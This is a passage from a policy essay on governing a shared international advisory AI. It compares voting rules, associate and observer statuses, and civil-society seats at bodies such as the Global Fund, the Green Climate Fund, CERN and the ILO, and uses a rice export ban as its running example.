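Gavi, which buys vaccines for poorer countries, has a more mixed board. *Building a Global Alliance for Compute Power*, a draft paper from ITS Rio, a Brazilian research institute, describes its 28 seats. Eighteen go to representatives of governments, UN agencies, foundations and other groups, nine to independent experts and one to the chief executive, who does not vote. Donor governments and developing-country governments have five seats each. Five of 27 votes could not block a decision even under a two-thirds rule, so recipients depend on persuading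 the experts and agencies.

ITS Rio wants a similar alliance to buy computing power. Digital Watch's *WS #462 Bridging the Compute Divide a Global Alliance for AI* (2025) records a 2025 panel at which ITS Rio's director, Fabro Steibel, described how Gavi divides the work. One group handles the money, another specifies what to buy, and another decides how to distribute it. The panel mostly discussed access to computing power, and a poorer country could gain that access through such an alliance without any say in governing an advisory AI.

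### One proposal under two rules

Suppose the Global Fund's board votes on a proposal to spend more on the poorest countries, and only the United States, Japan and Germany, which each have their own seat, oppose it. The recipient half votes 10 to 0 in favour and the donor half 7 to 3. The proposal passes because both halves exceed the required two-thirds majority.

The Environment Facility has 186 participating countries, and 183 of them (98%) would be in favour. But the three opponents are among its largest contributors. If they have provided 45% of all contributions, a figure assumed here for illustration, the supporters have provided only 55%, so the proposal fails.

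A proposal can also fail at the Global Fund and pass at the Environment Facility. Suppose the three large donors support one that Britain, France and the foundation and business representatives oppose. The Global Fund's donor half votes 6 to 4 in favour, which is less than two-thirds, so the proposal fails. Foundations and companies have no vote at the Environment Facility. If Britain and France have provided 20% of contributions there, again an assumption, supporters account for 80% of contributions and 184 of the 186 countries, so the proposal passes.

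The Global Fund's rule limits what the largest donors can do alone. The United States has provided about a third of the fund's money but holds one of 20 votes. The Environment Facility's rule lets a few large donors block a proposal, but recipients can also block one if 75 countries refuse to support it. The facility counts all past contributions, so a donor that stops paying loses its share of the votes only gradually, as other donors pay in more.

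### Deadlock at the Green Climate Fund

The Green Climate Fund began work without a voting rule. Under its founding document, the board had to decide by consensus and write a procedure for cases where consensus failed. Until it wrote one, any of the 24 members could block a decision.

In 2014, developed countries proposed linking votes on the Green Climate Fund's board to contributions, and developing countries refused, according to Bose's *Intense discussions at GCF Board prior to adoption of decision on voting* (2019), a report for Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries' interests. The fund's staff reviewed other bodies' voting systems in *Decision-making Procedures for the Board in the Absence of Consensus* (2015), but members still could not agree on a system.

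The dispute became serious in 2018. A July board meeting broke down, though three months later in Bahrain the board approved more than a billion dollars of projects, according to Devex's *In Bahrain, UN Green Climate Fund board meeting*. *Developing world split on climate finance at UN flagship fund* (2019), a post on Climate Finance Advisory's blog, reports that the United States vetoed a Chinese bid for a loan in October 2018. It also reports that representatives of the most vulnerable countries joined rich countries in asking for a voting rule, while emerging economies resisted. The blog is a weak source, but the split it describes fits other accounts.

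Several developed countries then made new contributions conditional on a voting rule. In July 2019 the co-chairs, from Sudan and Britain, proposed requiring two-thirds of the whole board and two-thirds of each half. The American member wanted a 75% threshold, while the Egyptian member wanted any three members of one half to be able to block a policy. Eight members negotiated overnight and agreed on the four-fifths rule at about 3 a.m. on 9 July. With all 24 members voting, four-fifths means 20 votes, so any five opponents can block a proposal. The extra condition about each half therefore matters only when exactly four members oppose a proposal and all four come from the same half.

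The board still needs consensus to deny particular developing countries a type of finance, to amend the voting procedure, to close the fund, or to let donors restrict their contributions to particular regions or sectors. The Liberian member, Jeremiah Sokan, pointed out that the voting rule weakened the least developed countries. They had only one seat, which had been enough to block a decision, but under the rule they needed three allies.

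The new procedure could itself get stuck. In 2021 the board disagreed about how to measure the results of its projects (Bose, 2021, *Green Fund Board wrangles over decision-making procedures*). The co-chairs ruled that further talks might still produce consensus. Developed countries objected, and the fund's lawyers advised that the ruling needed four-fifths support. It received 12 votes to 8, with four abstentions. African members said the four-fifths rule applied only when the co-chairs had declared consensus impossible. A small group kept negotiating and settled the original question on the last day of the meeting.

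The procedure worked as its supporters had hoped in July 2024, when the board voted to approve $151 million for a project to help farmers in the Horn of Africa adapt to climate change. According to GCF Watch's *UPDATES* (2024), a publication by civil society observers, only the American member objected, because American policy barred support for some of the countries involved. Before 2019, that objection could have stopped the project.

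Even so, deadlock explains only part of the fund's slowness, because delays after approval have causes other than the board's voting rule. Climate Home News' *UN fund removes veto power over climate projects* reports an analysis that found the fund had paid out only 10% of the money it had approved in its first four years.

The United States left the Green Climate Fund in January 2026. The fund told reporters that it had enough money for every project it had approved (Lee, 2026, *Korea-based Green Climate Fund says recent U.S. withdrawal won't affect operations*). In October it announced a second record year, with more than $3 billion in new financing (Green Climate Fund, 2026, *GCF financing tops USD 3 billion for consecutive record year*). But new projects can draw on money that donors promised years earlier. At the UN climate conference in November, the fund was asking governments for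 another round of contributions, and the amount they give will show more clearly what the American departure costs.

### Who decides when nobody votes

Formal votes are rare in these funds. The Global Environment Facility's Council had never held one by 2009, some 15 years after it adopted its rules. A formal vote is also slow to arrange, because the Facility's *Rules of Procedure for the GEF Council* (2024) generally allow it only at the meeting after the one where members receive the written motion, and the Council normally meets twice a year. The Multilateral Fund also works by consensus. As in other bodies that rarely vote, the voting rules still influence the bargaining.

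*Governance of the GEF* (Pérez del Castillo 2009), a study for the Environment Facility's own evaluation office, gives the most detailed evidence on whether recipients influence decisions. Pérez del Castillo interviewed 31 of the 32 Council members and officials from countries not on the Council. Of those interviewed, 74% said that replenishment negotiations, in which donors decide how much to give for the next four years, largely influenced the Council's goals and priorities. Donors replied that the Council still discussed those priorities rather than simply approving them. Most recipients regarded donor influence as inevitable.

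The interviews recorded opinions, and he did not trace particular decisions to see whose proposals succeeded. They are also 17 years old. In 2009 the Council agreed to invite four recipient representatives and two from civil society to later replenishment talks, which may have changed the balance. Still, his finding that donors had agreed on much of the agenda before the Council met is a good reason not to judge a parity board by its seats alone.

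Donors had the same kind of influence over the Green Climate Fund's voting rule. Developing countries held half the board's seats and had resisted a voting procedure for years, but accepted one when donors tied their next contributions to it. They still rejected votes weighted by money and won a rule that lets four of them block a decision.

Donors can also steer a fund by earmarking, giving money only for a particular country, disease or type of project. In 2013 the political scientists Devi Sridhar and Ngaire Woods called this "Trojan multilateralism", because donors pursue their own priorities through an international body. They were writing mainly about the World Bank and the World Health Organization, where earmarked money had grown quickly. The Green Climate Fund protects recipients from this better than most funds do, since any board member can veto a policy that would allow earmarking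 by region or sector.

Equal votes can also disappear when contributions change. The International Fund for Agricultural Development, which began work in 1977, divided its votes equally among rich countries, oil exporters and other developing countries. The oil exporters' contributions later fell, and in 1997 the members replaced this split with a system that tied many votes to contributions. GCERF, a smaller fund against violent extremism, gave up its two-group system almost immediately. According to its *Governance Documents Part 1* (2015), the fund's staff proposed a simple majority of the whole board instead, "for the sake of simplicity".

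### From a fund to a shared advisor

A fund's donors can refuse to pay at each replenishment. The consortium's members would pay for much of the advisor before anyone used it, and they could not recover what they had spent on training. So they would have less leverage over recipients than a fund's donors do, at least until the chips needed replacing.

States that hosted the data centres would have a power that donors to the Environment Facility lack. The World Bank holds the Facility's money as trustee, so a donor that loses a vote cannot take back what it has paid in. A host government could seize the machines or overrule their operators, and in Forethought's plan every host is a founder. If a parity board under that plan voted to stop the advisor from helping with food export bans, the rule would last only as long as the host states allowed it.

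Engineers could make that harder by designing the advisor so that nobody could change its refusal rules without digital keys held by both halves of the board. A host that had the machines and a copy of the model could probably get around this eventually, but it would have to break the agreement openly, and other members would have a chance to respond.

Recipients' votes would also affect contributors more directly than they do in an aid fund. A fund's donors do not depend on its grants, so recipients help decide how to spend what is in effect a gift. The advisor's contributors would be among its main users, so an equally split board would let non-members restrict what members could ask a machine that members had built for themselves. Contributors would probably resist this more strongly than they resist sharing control of aid.

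Contributors have occasionally accepted something close to an equal split, as in the Montreal Protocol. When governments signed it in 1987, tightening the limits on ozone-damaging chemicals required the support of two-thirds of the parties voting, and those supporters had to account for at least half of the consumption of the chemicals. This favoured rich countries, which used most of them. In 1990 the parties replaced the consumption test with separate majorities among developing countries and among the rest. Limits adopted this way bind every party, including the donors.

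But the donors needed the developing countries' cooperation. China and India were expected to make many more refrigerators, and their use of the chemicals could have cancelled out much of what other countries gave up. Both joined the Protocol only after its members had agreed to create the Multilateral Fund. A consortium would have a similar reason to offer equal votes if it needed other states to obey a limit on training AI. That reason would apply only to the few states able to break the limit, so Chad would benefit only if one of them, such as India, insisted on terms that covered everyone.

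### About 150 states and ten seats

A shared advisory AI has no obvious equivalent of a recipient. The Global Environment Facility mostly defines recipients as countries that qualify for World Bank loans or for help from the UN Development Programme. By that test, China could be a recipient despite its computing power. Norway would not be a recipient, and if it stayed out of the consortium, it would not be a contributor either.

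The consortium could instead give the second half of the board to all states that had not contributed. If Norway had not contributed, it would then sit with Chad, and Norway's better-staffed delegation might speak for the whole group. Some states would also move between the two halves over time. Aidspan, which monitors the Global Fund, listed seven public donors without a place on the fund's board. Among them were Russia and China, which had formerly received grants, and India, which still did. The Global Fund now offers smaller donors a shared non-voting seat if each has pledged at least $10 million. The consortium would need a similar threshold, because otherwise a state could pay a token amount to move into the contributors' half.

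Dividing the board by income would also put states with opposite interests on the same side. India, which exports rice, would sit with states that import it. Four votes would block a proposal under the Global Fund's rule, so India could not do so alone, but the importers would have one fewer vote for blocking. The consortium could instead group states by interest, as the Seabed Authority does with its chambers, but the states that import rice are not the same as those that import medicine or fertiliser, and a separate group for every subject would soon become unmanageable. Income is a cruder test, but it works for more of the advisor's decisions.

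If about 150 states shared the ten seats, about 15 would share each seat. With three-year terms and strict rotation, a country would hold its seat for three years out of every 45 and rely on other countries to represent it the rest of the time.

Grouping countries into constituencies can work badly for recipients, as it did at the Global Environment Facility. Pérez del Castillo found that in 2009, 74% of recipient countries were dissatisfied with how constituencies were composed and run, as were 87% of those not on the Council. The Caribbean constituency had 16 countries and the Pacific one 14, while ten constituencies, mostly those of large donors, had only one. Members complained that their representatives rarely met them, sent them too little information and did not pass on their concerns. Each constituency received $2,000 to organise itself. In many of them, the country with the most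 votes kept the seat instead of sharing it.

Smaller donors to the Global Fund also share seats. The Global Fund's *Constituencies* lists one seat for Canada, Switzerland and Australia together and another for "Point Seven", which Aidspan listed as Denmark, Norway, Sweden, the Netherlands, Ireland and Luxembourg. These countries have similar policies and plenty of diplomats, but fifteen states spread across a continent would need paid staff to prepare positions and explain the advisor's rules. The consortium would have to fund the staff without deciding what they said.

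The Environment Facility partly addresses disagreements within a constituency by letting the Council member cast each country's vote separately. Suppose India and Bangladesh share a South Asian seat, and India wants the advisor to answer questions about export bans while Bangladesh wants it to refuse. The member could record one vote each way. At the Global Fund, each seat has a single vote, and Forethought notes that World Bank directors cannot split theirs. Separate votes would protect the less powerful members of a constituency even if they never held its seat. The board could still use seats for discussion and for drafting rules, where 150 participants would be too many.

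### Which decisions should need both majorities

The rules on refusals and on publishing answers, which would suit a double test like the EU's, should need both majorities here too, because they affect outsiders even if those outsiders don't use the advisor. Appointing whoever enforces those rules should also need both majorities, because a director appointed by contributors could interpret a strict rule loosely. Forethought's plan would give outsiders no such role.

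The board would vote only on standing rules, because a ministry would not want 20 governments to read its questions. Staff would apply the rules, and board members would need a way to challenge how staff applied them. At the Environment Facility, any four Council members can demand a review of a project they think breaks the rules, and the Facility's head cannot endorse the project until the Council finds that it complies. Four members of the advisor's board could similarly demand a review of a type of answer. They would need a published summary of what members had been asking to know when to demand one.

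Deadlock also has different consequences for an advisory AI than for a fund. When a fund's board is deadlocked, nobody receives the money, so delay mostly hurts recipients. With an advisor, whom delay hurts depends on what the advisor does by default. If it answered questions about food exports until the board forbade it, the rice importers' equal seats would help them much less.

When the Global Fund's board acts without a meeting, its rules make it easier to refuse funding than to approve it. Four members of either half can block a motion, except that a motion to refuse funding passes unless four members of each half object. A shared advisor could use the same procedure for a short list of dangerous subjects. Four members of either half could then stop it from answering, and overturning a refusal would take four objections from each half.

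Access to the advisor needs a different protection. The consortium might want to cut off a state that attacked its neighbours, but members could also threaten exclusion to win votes. The Green Climate Fund can exclude particular developing countries from its finance only by consensus. That rule would be too strict for an advisor, since the attacker's allies could block the exclusion. Requiring approval from two-thirds of each half of the board would be more workable, and it would stop contributors from punishing a state for how it voted unless two-thirds of the recipients' half agreed.

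The donors' half of the board could keep sole control of construction and of security inside the data centres. Giving it sole control of recipients' access would be harder to justify, even though the recipients had not paid, because donors who can close recipients' accounts can influence every vote the recipients cast.

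## Associate members and observers

Founders unwilling to share votes with outsiders could still give them some of the rights of membership. An associate member has some of a member's rights and duties but no vote, or a limited one. An observer may attend meetings, and sometimes speak, without a vote. The rights attached to either label can vary widely, so it helps to consider eight separately: to attend meetings, see the papers, speak, propose decisions, use the facility, bid for contracts, vote on some matters, and become a full member later.

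The table compares these rights at six bodies. CERN runs particle accelerators near Geneva. The European Space Agency (ESA) has cooperation agreements with Canada and several European non-members. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 divides its parties into consultative parties, which make decisions, and non-consultative parties, which do not. The Arctic Council is a forum of the eight states with Arctic territory. The International Energy Agency (IEA) coordinates the emergency oil stocks of its members, mostly rich states, and calls its closest partners association countries. States outside the OECD can adhere to its AI Principles. A dash means the body offers no such right.

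| Status | Attend | See papers | Speak | Propose decisions | Use the facility | Bid for contracts | Vote | Become a full member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN associate members | Most sessions | Most | Yes | No | Yes | Up to a cap | No | Yes |
| CERN observers | Public sessions, some others | Some | Some | No | By separate agreement | No | No | After a period as associate |
| ESA cooperating states | Some | Some | Some | Some | Some programmes | Some | Canada only, on programmes it joins | European states |
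| Antarctic non-consultative parties | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, for research | – | No | Yes |
| Arctic Council observers | Some | Some | Some | Projects, through a member | – | – | No | No |
| IEA association countries | Some | Some | Some | No | Data and training | – | No | Only if in the OECD |
| Non-member adherents to the OECD AI Principles | Some | Some | Some | No | – | – | No | By separate accession |

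The right to attend can give a state very little. Under CERN's (2023) rules of procedure, observers may attend the Council's open sessions, but so may anyone else. They join restricted sessions only for items the Council chooses. Associates attend all restricted sessions but no closed ones, where members deal with elections and relations with other states. Papers go only to those entitled to attend the session, so a state excluded from a session usually cannot read its papers. Associates can speak, but only a member state or the Council's president can propose an amendment, and a member must second it.

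Canada has the most generous status in the table. It has cooperated with ESA since 1979, sits on the agency's council, and votes on the programmes it helps fund. A consortium could similarly let a non-member vote on only one subject, such as food exports.

Arctic Council observers have much less of a voice. The Council's observer manual describes their primary role as observing and encourages them to contribute mainly through the working groups. Six Indigenous peoples' organisations have the stronger status of permanent participant. Their representatives attend every meeting, sit with the ministers and can propose projects, according to The Arctic Institute's *A Timeline of the Arctic Council in Context* (2020). They have no vote, but the eight member states must consult them fully before deciding.

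### How often partial status led to membership

CERN has the best record. In 2010 its Council opened membership to states anywhere in the world and created associate membership (*Hundred and Fifty-Fifth Session of Council*, 2010). Ordinary associates can keep that status indefinitely, while those in the "pre-stage" must spend at least two years preparing for full membership. Five states have entered the pre-stage, and four of them (Israel, Serbia, Estonia and Slovenia) are now members. Serbia took seven years and Estonia about three.

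Cyprus was the exception, because it asked to become an ordinary associate instead of a full member. It had become a pre-stage associate in 2016, and a task force later found that it met most of the criteria but that its physics community needed to grow and needed more funding. The Council agreed to the change in 2025 (CERN, *Council Resolution on the Admission of the Republic of Cyprus*, 2025). No ordinary associate has become a full member. CERN's *Our Member States* lists 11 associates, including India, Pakistan, Brazil and Chile. Some may prefer to remain associates because full membership costs much more.

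*CERN's Enlargement Policy* (Tsesmelis, 2017) says that an ordinary associate pays at least 10% of what it would owe as a member. An associate in the pre-stage to membership starts at 25% or more and pays a rising share. Neither can pay less than 1 million Swiss francs a year. A state that would owe 20 million francs as a member could therefore become an ordinary associate for 2 million, while a state that would owe 2 million would have to pay half. The minimum is hardest on small and poor states, though it is far less than the $10 billion that a board seat might cost in Forethought's plan. CERN also caps associates' contracts and staff posts according to their contributions.

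Besides paying, applicants for membership need a solid base in particle physics and a sufficiently developed industry, and every existing member must agree to admit them. The founders of a shared advisory AI could set similar conditions, such as having a national institute able to test AI systems. Poor states would find such conditions hard to meet without help, but would at least have something to work towards.

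ESA has also promoted many of its cooperating states to membership, including Hungary, the Czech Republic, Romania, Poland, Estonia and Slovenia. The Czech Republic took about five years and Hungary about 12. As European states joining a European agency, they were easier to admit than a distant state would be.

The Antarctic Treaty's consultative parties, which take part in decisions, have almost stopped admitting other states to their group. Ferrada (2026), in *The 2026 Deadlock Over Consultative Status Under the Antarctic Treaty*, counts 29 consultative parties among the treaty's 58. Twelve are the original signatories, which keep their status whatever research they do. The other 17 are among the 46 states that joined later (37%). Many of the remaining later arrivals have never applied. Ukraine became the 28th consultative party in 2004 and the Czech Republic the 29th in 2014, and no applicant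 has succeeded since.

To gain consultative status under the Antarctic Treaty, a state must conduct "substantial" scientific research in Antarctica, for example by building a station or sending an expedition. It must also have joined the treaty's environmental protocol and win the consensus of the existing consultative parties. The treaty does not define "substantial". In *Attainment of consultative status by parties to the Antarctic Treaty*, Hughes, Gray and Ager (2024) compared the scientific publications of recent entrants with those of states still without that status, and found that the very low output that sufficed more than 20 years ago no longer appears to be enough.

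Politics has made the test even harder to pass. Belarus first applied in 2019 and Canada in 2021. Ukraine, as a consultative party, can block Belarus, which supported Russia's invasion. Russia and China questioned whether Canada's research was substantial enough. According to Ferrada, the two applications became linked, so that opposition to one made opposition to the other more likely. Türkiye also applied in 2026, and the meeting in Hiroshima that May admitted none of the three. Only 15 of the 29 non-consultative parties attended, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Host Country Communiqué* (2026), so nearly half did not use their right to be there.

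The other bodies offer associates and observers little or no path to full membership. Arctic Council observers can never become members because they have no Arctic territory. The IEA began its association scheme in 2015 with China, Indonesia and Thailand, and no association country became a full member in the following ten years. IEA members must belong to the OECD and normally hold oil stocks equal to 90 days of net imports. India, which is not in the OECD, asked for full membership in 2023. Colombia and Costa Rica adhered to the OECD's AI Principles in 2019 and joined the OECD in 2020 and 2021, but both had begun their accession talks years before the principles existed.

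### The African Union joins the G20

The African Union, which has 55 member states, became a permanent member of the G20 in September 2023 after more than a decade as a regular guest at summits. During that time, South Africa was the only African state with a seat. The African Union's leaders campaigned for a permanent place, the United States endorsed the idea in 2022, and India proposed it to the other members during its 2023 presidency. Admission required no fee or test, only the agreement of the existing members.

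Before the African Union became a member of the G20, it attended as a guest and depended on each year's host for an invitation. It now takes part in the preparatory meetings, where officials negotiate most of the final text, and it can withhold its consent. Its 55 member governments must also agree on a common position, and its chair normally changes every year.

The G20 has no treaty to protect its members' places. South Africa had been a member since the group began, but in November 2025 President Trump said that the United States, as the next host, would not invite it to the 2026 summit. A seat on an advisor's council would be safer if a treaty created it and set out how a state could lose it.

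India's ban on rice exports shows how little a seat in an international body may change. The ban began about seven weeks before the African Union joined the G20 at the New Delhi summit, and several African states were large buyers. Some, including Cameroon and Côte d'Ivoire, obtained exemptions for fixed quantities by asking India directly, and the ban lasted until September 2024. The G20 had no power to lift it. A consortium would control its own advisor, so a seat there could matter more, but only if it came with influence over the rules on what the advisor may answer.

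### Who sees the questions

An outsider might benefit more from seeing the questions members put to the advisor than from having a vote. A small state's vote would rarely change a result, and under Forethought's plan it would never change an ordinary one. The questions, however, would reveal what members were planning. If Senegal learned that an exporter's trade ministry had asked about the best month to restrict rice sales, it could buy early, find another supplier or protest before the restriction began.

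Members would want to hide the list for the same reason. Their questions would expose military plans, bargaining positions and budget problems. CERN, whose work is less sensitive, classifies documents on its relations with states as confidential in principle, and normally records only the conclusions of closed sessions. Members would also hide their questions from one another, so most likely only the advisor's staff would see the full list.

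The consortium could release part of the information instead:

- Counts by subject, such as four questions about cereal exports this quarter. These would protect members poorly if only one of them exported much rice, because everyone would know who had asked.
- The full list after a delay. After a year it would be too late to buy rice, but outsiders could learn whether the advisor had helped with a ban and use that in arguing for a change to the rules.
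- Access for an inspector whom non-members help to choose. The inspector could report whether staff had applied the refusal rules without revealing any question.

An inspector's report seems the most realistic of these options, since it would reveal the least about any one member. It would help outsiders only if the rules already protected them. If the rules let the advisor plan export bans, for example, the inspector would find no violation.

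### The rice ban with an observer in the room

Suppose Senegal, which imports much of its rice, has partial status in a consortium that uses CERN's rules. The council considers whether a member that asks the advisor about restricting food exports must give its customers 30 days' notice before acting on the answer. Months later, a member that exports rice asks the advisor how to design an export ban.

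As an observer, Senegal would see the draft rule only if the council invited it to that item. As an associate, it would normally get the paper two weeks ahead and could argue for the rule in a restricted session. If the draft omitted the notice period, Senegal would need one member to propose the addition in writing 48 hours before the session and another to second it. The members would then vote. If they moved the item to a closed session, Senegal would have to leave.

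Neither status would give Senegal any influence beyond the rule itself. Once the ministry had asked its question, Senegal could not change the answer, the date of the ban or the list of exempt buyers, and it would probably not know that the ministry had asked.

That influence could still be worth something. If Senegal imported 100,000 tonnes a month and the ban raised the price by $100 a tonne (both figures are invented), a month's notice would let it buy an extra month's supply and save up to $10 million. The real saving would be smaller, because other importers would also buy early and push up the price.

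### A first step or a substitute

Partial status is valuable as much for the experience it gives as for the chance of full membership. Delegates learn how the institution works, meet the people who run it and train staff at home. The Polar Connection's *Observers to the Arctic Council and their Benefits* describes observers sitting at the back of the room, gathering information for their own policies and building relationships with senior officials, though they contribute mostly in the working groups. Such contacts matter more in bodies that work by consensus, because a good argument can change a draft without a vote. Founders also give up little by granting partial status, so they might grant it years before they would consider granting a vote. CERN's four promotions and the African Union's seat show that partial status can lead to full membership.

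The argument against partial status is that it makes an institution look inclusive while the same states keep making the decisions. When Croatia became a CERN associate, Research Professional News reported that this gave it "a say in how the organisation is run", although Croatia had gained a seat without a vote. Associates contribute to CERN's budget, but members decided in closed session how to treat associates that fall behind on payments. Founders who could point to 50 observers might also feel less pressure to make any of them members, and an observer that valued its place might complain less.

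Members can also suspend or withhold observer status because of an unrelated dispute. CERN suspended Russia's observer status in March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine. The European Union has sought formal observer status at the Arctic Council since 2008. Canada objected at first because of the EU's ban on trade in seal products, and the application has never received final approval. An importing state that publicly attacked a member's rice ban would run a similar risk.

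CERN's pre-stage and the deadlocked Antarctic system differ more in how an outsider gains further rights than in the rights it starts with. Both require every existing member's agreement, but CERN adds a timetable, a task force visit and a report on what the applicant still lacks. An Antarctic applicant can spend years on research and still fail because of a war in which it may have no part. Hughes and colleagues warn that states that see no effective way to gain a voice may question the treaty system's legitimacy.

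A consortium could copy the seabed rule for mining plans and make admission the default. An associate that met published conditions for, say, five years would become a member unless two-thirds of the members voted against it, so no single rival could block it. Founders would probably accept this more readily if it gave new members a vote on the refusal rules than if it gave them a vote on the budget. Chad would also have to be able to meet the conditions. If they required a fixed payment or a national AI industry, the poorest states could remain observers indefinitely, like those that hold only the equity reserved for states in good standing.

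## Seats for civil society, companies and citizens

Governments hold nearly all the votes and statuses compared so far, and some of them, dictatorships above all, do not speak for their people. Other people have no government to speak for them. Myanmar denies citizenship to most Rohingya, a Muslim minority, and more than a million of them live in camps in Bangladesh. In June 2023 the World Food Programme, short of donations, cut their food ration to $8 a month each, and India banned rice exports seven weeks later. If Bangladesh had a vote on the advisor's rice rules, it would want cheap imports for its own citizens, which might also help the Rohingya. It would be less help to them if a member asked the advisor how to move refugees back across a border, because Bangladesh wants the Rohingya to return to Myanmar.

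Governments also tend to want different things from AI than other groups do. Before the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva in July 2026, its organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put building capacity first, while most other groups put safety first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) notes that the joint statement of the Group of 77 and China at the meeting did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. Uruguay, which had spoken for the same group in New York five months earlier, referred to human rights law in its own statement. A bloc's common position can therefore omit a concern that some of its governments hold.

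### Votes, speaking rights and a lottery

International bodies have given people outside government anything from half the votes to a chance to offer advice. The table lists five arrangements, strongest first.

| Body | Seats outside government | Power | Who picks the holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Labour Organization (ILO) | One employers' and one workers' delegate per state, beside two government delegates | Half the votes at the yearly conference | Governments, in agreement with the main employers' and workers' organisations |
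| Global Fund | Two for non-governmental organisations (NGOs) and one for affected communities in the recipient half; one each for business and foundations in the donor half | One of 20 votes each | Each delegation |
| UNAIDS, the UN's joint programme on HIV | Five for NGOs, three of them from developing countries | Speaking, no vote | The NGOs propose and the board approves |
| Green Climate Fund | Two civil-society and two private-sector "active observers" | Speaking in open sessions, no vote | Accredited organisations |
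| Global Assembly (2021) | 100 people drawn by lottery | Advice | Chance, within the organisers' rules |

The ILO, which sets international labour standards, has 187 member states with four conference votes each, or 748 in total. A new convention needs two-thirds of the votes cast, which is 499 if everyone votes. Governments hold two of each state's four votes, or 374 in total, so they also need the support of at least 125 employers' or workers' delegates.

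With a shared advisor, votes like these would divide countries internally. An export ban lowers the price the exporting country's farmers receive, so a delegate for Indian rice farmers would probably vote with consumers in Senegal. Senegalese rice farmers, who gain when imports are expensive, might side with the Indian government. In the earlier ten-state vote on whether the advisor should refuse to help restrict food exports, seven states wanted it to refuse. Suppose each state instead had two government votes, one farmers' vote and one consumers' vote, and all the delegates followed their own group's interest. Refusal would get 24 of 40 votes, or 60%, short of the ILO's two-thirds threshold. It would still get only 63% if the farmers' delegates from Germany and Barbados, which grow almost no rice, abstained. Importing governments might therefore resist seats that represented their own farmers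 better.

At the Global Fund, civil society has three votes in the recipient half of the board. Blocking a proposal takes four votes from that half, so these delegations need at least one government to join them. The communities' delegation began without a vote and gained one within a few years.

A citizens' assembly doesn't rely on organised groups to represent people. To form the Global Assembly, which discussed the climate crisis for 68 hours in late 2021, organisers chose 100 points on the map by lottery, weighted by population. Local organisations recruited candidates near each point, and a second lottery balanced the final group by age, gender and other traits. A sample of 100 can resemble the world's population and still miss most small countries. Chad, with 21 million of the world's 8.2 billion people, would have nobody in about 77% of such lotteries. The UN's refugee agency counts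 roughly 4.4 million stateless people. The chance of drawing any of them would be about 5%, so they would need reserved seats.

### How much influence the seats bring

There is less evidence on influence than on access. Jonas Tallberg and colleagues (2018) surveyed more than 400 NGOs active in five international organisations, and interviewed officials. They found that groups gained influence mainly by supplying information that officials wanted, which explained their success better than money, networks or public campaigns. The study relied largely on the groups' own judgement of their influence. NGOs might have less influence in a consortium, because its officials could ask the advisor instead. Outside groups would keep an advantage only on facts that the advisor's data barely record, such as food prices in villages in Chad.

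Other research finds that access has had little effect. Andreas Dür and Dirk De Bièvre (2007) concluded that NGOs had gained access to European trade policymakers but had hardly changed trade policy. In *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that civil society gained more ways to take part in the summits from Bletchley to New Delhi but little influence on agendas or outcomes. They write as participants, and their article does not measure influence. The earlier survey of 49 organisations, which Forethought also summarises, linked non-state access to legitimacy but not to problem-solving, so founders could gain legitimacy by granting seats that change little.

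Citizens' assemblies have had the most effect where someone was ready to act on their recommendations. In Ireland, 99 randomly chosen citizens recommended legalising abortion in 2017, and 66% of voters agreed in a referendum the next year. In France, President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on a climate assembly's proposals "without filter", but its 150 members later graded the government's response at 3.3 out of 10. The Global Assembly had no formal role at the UN climate summit that received its declaration, and it is hard to find the declaration's influence in anything governments agreed there.

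### Whom the delegates answer to

Whoever selects the delegates can weaken these seats by choosing people loyal to them. The United States left the ILO in 1977, partly because it thought the workers' and employers' delegates of communist states took orders from their governments. It returned in 1980. An ILO committee hears complaints about such delegates, and the conference can refuse to seat one by a two-thirds vote. A council governing a shared advisory AI would need a similar check, because a dictator would otherwise nominate his own supporters as civil society delegates.

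When groups choose their own delegates instead, the seats go to those already organised and funded for international meetings. Derechos Digitales' *Multistakeholder Participation in the United Nations Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a letter to the Dialogue's co-chairs that 32 organisations signed in April 2026. Eight of them also signed a letter that July about a separate UN commission. Many of the signatories are from the Global South, but most work on digital rights or the media, and neither list includes a farmers' association, so they would be far better placed to argue about surveillance than about rice farming.

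NGOs are also unelected, and their views may differ from those of the public. In a 2024 Ipsos poll, 80% of Indonesians and 39% of Americans thought AI products did more good than harm. The Indonesian sample probably overrepresented city dwellers with internet access, but the result still suggests that a Jakarta NGO that is cautious about AI may not speak for most Indonesians. Choosing citizens by lottery avoids this problem, but those citizens have nobody to report to, and their role ends when the meetings do.

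Delegates from poorer countries need someone to pay for travel, translation and staff. If member states paid year by year, they could stop funding critics. A fixed share of the consortium's budget, which members could not cut for one delegation alone, would better protect delegates' independence.

### The company that builds the advisor

The developer would have power even without a seat. Its engineers would know which questions the guardrail misjudges and how much a new rule would cost to add. If they told the council that a stricter rule on food exports would spoil the advisor's answers on famine relief, few ministers could check the claim. The council could threaten to replace the company, but the threat would weaken as the advisor came to depend on the company's staff.

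In the early years of Intelsat, the satellite project that Forethought takes as its model, a private American firm called Comsat both cast the United States' votes and managed the satellites. Other members objected, and under the permanent agreements of 1971 the organisation's own staff took over management during the 1970s.

The best argument for giving a company a formal seat is openness. Without one, it would still lobby its home government in private, whereas a delegate has to take a position that others can hear and answer. But the delegate doesn't need a vote to do this. If the developer took the business seat in the contributors' half of a board like the Global Fund's, it could block a stricter refusal rule with the support of only three governments. The consortium could instead require the company by contract to attend, disclose its test results, answer questions, and leave when the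 council discusses its fees or replacement. The developer's employees might deserve a separate channel, because they would often see a fault first and their elected representative could warn the council without going through management.

Companies may also find it easier than their critics to gain seats. In July 2026, 37 organisations and several academics objected to the apparent lack of civil society and academic members on a new AI commission at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. They warned against letting state and corporate perspectives alone shape AI governance (ECNL, *Open Letter to ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin*, 2026). ARTICLE 19 (2025), a free-expression organisation, had earlier published a joint letter seeking safeguards against corporate capture and state dominance in the UN's scientific panel on AI.

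### What outsiders asked for in Geneva

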